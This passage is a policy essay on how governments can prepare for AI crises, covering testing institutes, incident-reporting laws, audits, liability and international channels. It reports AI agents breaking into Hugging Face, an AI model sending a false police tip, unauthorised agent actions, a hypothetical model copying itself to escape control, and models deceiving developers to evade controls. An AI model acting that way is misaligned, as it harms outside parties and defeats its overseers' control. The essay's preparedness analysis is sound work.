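The government withheld the lessons from local councils, which pay for much of that care. NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 week 1* notes that doctors' representatives and others later told the inquiry that ministers had not carried out the recommendations. One reason was that civil servants who worked on pandemics had moved to planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. In both countries, officials saw the danger and believed it was real, but they then gave priority to other work, and nobody outside the responsible departments could make them finish the work on preparedness.

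Exercise Cygnus was about flu, so completing all its recommendations would still have left a gap. The British plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry warns in its *Module 1 report* that another pandemic is likely in the near to medium future. Its chair thought the most important remedy was an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, but ministers declined to create one (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

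### What preparation bought South Korea

South Korea had a warning in 2015, when a traveller returned with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The country had struggled to test people quickly enough, so its legislature changed the law to let officials approve new tests within days in an emergency.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases of Covid-19, health officials asked more than 20 companies to develop tests. They approved a test eight days later. By mid-March, laboratories had tested more than 250,000 people. Britain had tested about 30,000 by 12 March, when it stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital.

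By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain, where the death rate was roughly 60 times as high. Testing explains only some of that difference, because South Koreans also wore masks early, the government quarantined travellers, and many people remembered MERS. The speed of the approvals is easier to trace to preparation, because the legal power came from the 2016 reform. South Korea made that reform only after a small epidemic, so it learned from a warning shot rather than acting on foresight alone.

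Chatham House found a similar pattern in other crises, which speed up the use of existing legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones.

### Testing institutes and emergency plans

Suppose an unreleased AI model copied itself tonight onto computers that a company rents out. Somebody would have to notice, one agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the owner switch the computers off. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios like this to work out what a government must be able to do, without first estimating how likely each scenario is. The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI.

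They rated 13 government capabilities and judged that a competent government would usually have to prepare 12 of them in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute for any. A government that has prepared most of these capabilities may therefore be much less ready than it looks. If each of 12 indispensable capabilities independently has a 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 89 percent.

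The ratings are tentative because Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities they listed, each at most twice, and relied on their own judgement. A response with one part missing might also do some good in practice. Still, the exercise reveals a gap that doesn't depend on the ratings. Britain's risk register treats AI as a slow, chronic problem, and the assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. No British body is responsible for working out what all departments together would need in an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which would take very few resources.

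Testing institutes mainly help officials notice a danger and believe it is real. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". The best evidence that such institutes change minds is how quickly Burnham spoke out after his briefing. But an institute can only warn about what it measures. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorism, reports that the American institute's agreements with developers cover cybersecurity, biological security and chemical weapons, which leaves out ordinary attacks with bombs or guns. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, federal investigators reported in November that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist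 attacks.

Emergency plans make it easier to decide on a measure and carry it out. On 16 October, 88 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face intruders, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that companies should assume agents will find any weakness in their controls, build ways to stop agents quickly, hold drills and use outside auditors. The agencies also defined a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and beyond its operator's limits, and a near miss, in which this almost happens. Companies need shared definitions to report and count incidents consistently.

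The practices offer little guidance to the people an escaped agent might harm. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* cites roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. The writer is an executive of a security company and has a commercial interest in making this point, but Hugging Face was indeed neither training nor testing the agents that attacked it. A hospital or bank can't rely on the developer's plan, yet according to Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Preparing for AI incidents*, few organisations have added AI incidents to their own crisis plans.

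Government advice may also be too slow for the events it describes. Participants in a National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Responders would then need controls that stop an agent automatically, and would have to decide beforehand when those controls should act.

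AI companies have also been planning for a catastrophe, as Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. A plan for handling public anger may protect a company's business better than it protects the public, so governments still need their own plans.

### Reporting duties

Incident reporting helps governments detect dangers and gives sceptical officials better evidence than forecasts. Three laws covering developers of the most capable models set quite different deadlines and penalties.

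| Law | Start | Deadline for a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

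The American fines are tiny compared with what the largest developers spend on chips and servers. A company might still obey to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit. The European maximum is more serious, since a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

Definitions may be a bigger weakness than fines. Under the California law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. A legislature that wants to hear about warning shots while the harm is small has to ask for reports of near misses, which the federal agencies have now defined.

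A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached another organisation in May. Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident don't shorten these delays, and may reward a company for looking less carefully. Victims therefore also need a way to report incidents.

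Incident reports are useful only if someone can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that all these laws depend on a government that can find the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but leave those tasks undefined. They also say the EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems has been in force since August 2026, but it probably applies to little yet because the EU postponed the main high-risk rules.

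An audit can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not make them hire any. Under the voluntary accord, the White House now wants developers to have outside auditors by the end of December.

A good test of how to organise audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. False reports that a factory was within the limits fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, but an auditor picked by an AI developer has the same reason to report favourably,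 because it wants to be hired again.

Congress can also demand information through hearings, which require no new law and which the president cannot veto. Wiblin suggests that committees ask developers under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside companies

Tests before a release come too late for incidents that happen during training. External evaluators working inside a company could see such incidents as they happen and check whether managers ignored a warning, which helps with both detection and belief. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let such evaluators in, and the SAFE AI Act would require developers to accept government evaluators.

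Bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the banks they supervise. More than 100 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders in London lost over $6 billion, but none of them worked in the office responsible for the trades. Such failures alone are not a fair measure of supervision, because the bad trades that examiners prevent rarely become news. The case does show that evaluators need access to all of a company's work, including projects that managers consider routine. At an AI company, that would include internal models that nobody plans to sell.

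Employees already have much of this access. California protects staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so other employees may have weaker protection. The EU extended its general whistleblower rules to violations of the AI Act in August 2026. The United States has no comparable federal law, although Wiblin sees signs that more than two thirds of Congress could support one.

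Jacob Coxon's resignation is evidence that an insider can make politicians believe a warning and give it priority. Within days, dozens of members of Congress were promoting AI proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, and one policy adviser said that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. However, Coxon gave up his job to speak. Legal protection would help people who want to report a specific danger and keep their jobs, but a regulator would still need technical staff to check whether the danger is real.

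### Laws written before the disaster

Wiblin estimates that after a severe AI incident, politicians could be 10 or 100 times as willing to act as they are now. He wants people to draft excellent legislation today, while they have time to think. Drafting in advance helps people choose a measure, and Senator Kefauver's drug bill shows that it can work.

The Patriot Act is a more troubling precedent. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress could move that fast partly because officials had wanted many of the act's surveillance powers for years. Few members had time to read the final text. People with a draft ready can use a crisis to pass what they already wanted. The remedy is to publish drafts early, so that opponents have time to find the faults before a crisis.

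Several American drafts are already public. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of AI had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Computers have exceeded people at some mental tasks for decades, so a court would have to decide which tasks count.

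Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, and GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded the pause's limit. A low threshold makes the pause hard to evade but covers many systems that years of public use have shown to be manageable. People can argue about such details calmly now, but probably won't during an emergency.

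Some people who want preparation do not want a slowdown. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends measures meant to be cheap or useful even if the feared automation of AI research never happens. These include transparency, government expertise and ways of verifying agreements. Fist and colleagues worry that without such preparation, a backlash will produce poorly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Landes reports that local votes in November already passed about 33 measures restricting data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

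The president could still veto a law drafted in advance, but Congress can attach parts of it to bills the president can hardly refuse. Wiblin suggests using the annual defence bill to fund CAISSI properly. There is good reason to settle the funding first, because giving new duties to an agency without staff would repeat what went wrong with Hurricane Pam.

### Pre-mortems and a weekly council

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out why. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did this in 2026 for a major terrorist attack that uses AI. They counted an attack as major if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. The Harvard Gazette interviewed one of the researchers, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

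Casper expects such an attack to involve either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and alter. The developer of a commercial model can combine several safeguards and watch for suspicious users, but developers of open-weight models have no such control over downloaded copies. He estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If he is right, officials who see a dangerous ability appear in a closed model have about six months before it appears in open models, where it is much harder to contain.

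The researchers hope to prevent an attack, or at least to make the debate after one better informed. A pre-mortem helps people believe that an unprecedented event could happen and choose measures before it does. Psychological experiments suggest that people think of more explanations for an outcome when they treat it as certain, though the right one may not be among them. The Belfer group's prediction that attackers will use a weakly protected model is fairly safe, since attackers usually prefer the easiest route. It is useful because a government can compare its plans with the prediction now and see whether they cover open models at all.

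A one-time study soon goes out of date. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a weekly review. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials to go through incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to a single White House official with the authority to order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

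This would help with four of the five steps, from noticing the signs to choosing a measure. Easterly compares the present to the summer of 2001, when different agencies held separate pieces of evidence about the September 11 plot. After Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, a council could have met and asked all developers to check whether the agents were theirs.

Easterly's evidence is a partnership she ran at her agency, in which rival companies shared information about cyber threats. She admits that it lacked a regular schedule and the power to make anything happen. Companies may also be less frank about their own failures than about attacks by outsiders, particularly in front of competitors. The council would need no new law, so a president could set it up in a week and abolish it as quickly. As of early December it was still a proposal, though the White House's Super Intelligence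 Force could take on the job.

### Liability and insurance

Liability for harm gives a company a reason to put safety ahead of other business and to keep paying for safeguards after public attention has moved on. American developers already face ordinary lawsuits under state law. In 2025 the European Commission dropped its plan for a separate law on AI liability, but new EU rules make producers liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026.

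No company could pay for the largest harms, though, and the private pool required by American nuclear law would also fall far short. Reactor operators must buy insurance and commit to sharing the cost of a serious accident at any plant, which together provides about $16 billion. That would cover 0.8 percent of the hypothetical $2 trillion accident in the earlier example, where delay was worthwhile for a company only if it had to pay for more than half of the damage.

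Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way around this. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. If a failure that cost $10 million also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster, the extra damages would be $2 billion. The company could pay that, and would do so before the disaster happened. But the court would have to estimate that probability, and experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred could put the extra damages anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion.

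Insurers could also press companies to be careful, but many now prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general business cover. Insurers stopped covering terrorism in much the same way after September 11, and returned after Congress promised in 2002 to pay part of any very large loss. A similar promise for AI might bring them back, but taxpayers would then carry the risk of very large losses, which is the risk that matters most.

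Liability can also discourage companies from recording dangers. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. Pilots who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty, unless the mistake was deliberate or criminal, or caused an accident. Legislators could protect near-miss reports about AI in the same way, while keeping companies fully liable for any harm they cause.

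### Channels between countries

The Soviet Union and the United States set up a direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Their leaders used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain what their navies were doing. A similar channel for AI could help each government detect incidents and interpret them correctly. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, China could use the channel to help judge whether the attack was deliberate.

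The AI-incident hotline that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 has no comparable record yet, and either side may not answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Regular drills between the officials who would use the hotline might make it more reliable than one that leaders reserve for emergencies.

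Countries with less powerful AI industries could act together. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join EU members in admitting AI companies to their markets only after independent audits and pre-release tests. These countries would also share testing facilities and a common system for monitoring incidents, and bring an agreed programme to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency.

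The size of their markets gives these countries influence without having to wait for Washington or Beijing. But companies could withhold their best models, as some have done temporarily in Europe, leaving these countries without models that their rivals have. Conditions on sales also wouldn't directly govern models that a company uses only internally.

An agency that already exists when a crisis hits can greatly shorten negotiations. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and Chatham House credits the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, with giving them a place to negotiate. AI has no equivalent body. Chatham House also warns that countries left out of such institutions tend to receive rules that others wrote, as happened to poorer countries after the financial crisis. Middle powers therefore have a reason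 to build an institution before a crisis, whatever the United States and China decide.

### Captured agencies, abused powers and false confidence

Any agency that monitors the AI industry will depend on it for information and often for staff. An examiner who spends years inside a company, and may want to work there later, can come to see things as its managers do. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating examiners would help, as would paying them from a common fund, for which the experiment in Gujarat is fairly strong evidence. Publishing findings lets outsiders notice when an agency has become too lenient. These measures don't solve the shortage of experts, many of whom can earn far more at the companies.

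Emergency powers are a harder problem. Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major attack involving AI could lead to compulsory data collection, surveillance and limits on who may distribute models. After MERS, South Korea let health officials trace patients through their phone and bank card records, and in 2020 it published some patients' movements in enough detail for neighbours to identify them. The US government used the Patriot Act as the basis for collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this collection.

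Expiry dates are the usual safeguard, but they work slowly. Congress renewed the disputed part of the Patriot Act several times before letting it lapse in 2020. A government can reduce the danger more by choosing what to build first. Mengesha and colleagues tested the effect of refusing any capability whose use could hurt third parties, and found that coordination among institutions and between countries still ranked near the top. Coordination is safer to build because an agency can't do much harm by knowing whom to call. The power to shut down other people's computers could do a great deal of harm, but it was also one of the containment measures that could decide the outcome in some scenarios. A legislature that wants that power available should require a judge's approval within days and a fresh vote to extend it.

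Preparation can also make people complacent. The Senate committee that investigated the Hurricane Pam exercise asked whether it had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana had evacuation under control (*Senate Hearing 109-403*). In 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic, with South Korea ninth. The index counted plans and laboratories, which proved a poor guide in 2020 to whether leaders would use them. Surprise drills and deliberate attempts to break a plan are better tests, if someone independent publishes the failures and checks the fixes. In 2026 Britain let critics challenge its assessment of national emergency capabilities for the first time, but it still has no independent body to make departments act on the results.

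| Mechanism | Step it repairs | Status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Detection, belief | Working in Britain and the United States | They test only some dangers and cannot make governments act |
| AI emergency plans | Decision, carrying out | Voluntary US practices; no British body responsible for all departments | Victims largely left out; few powers to contain a system |
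| Incident reporting | Detection, belief | In force in California and the EU; New York follows in January 2027 | Near misses may fall outside the definitions |
| Outside audits | Detection, belief | Voluntary under the White House accord | Companies may choose their own auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Detection, belief | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Incomplete access, and capture over time |
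| Whistleblower protection | Detection, belief, priority | Partial in California; broader in the EU; no federal AI law | Useless unless somebody can check the claim |
| Legislation drafted in advance | Decision | Several bills in Congress | A veto, or a bad draft passed in haste |
| Pre-mortems | Belief, decision | Belfer Center study published | Nobody has to use the results |
| Weekly federal risk council | Detection, belief, priority, decision | Proposed | A president can ignore or abolish it |
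| Liability and insurance | Priority, carrying out | Ordinary lawsuits; many insurers can exclude AI | The largest harms exceed what any company can pay |
| US–China incident channel | Detection, belief | Agreed but unproven | Either side can refuse to answer |
| Middle-power market rules | Decision, carrying out | Proposed for the June 2027 summit | Companies can withhold models, and internal use escapes the rules |
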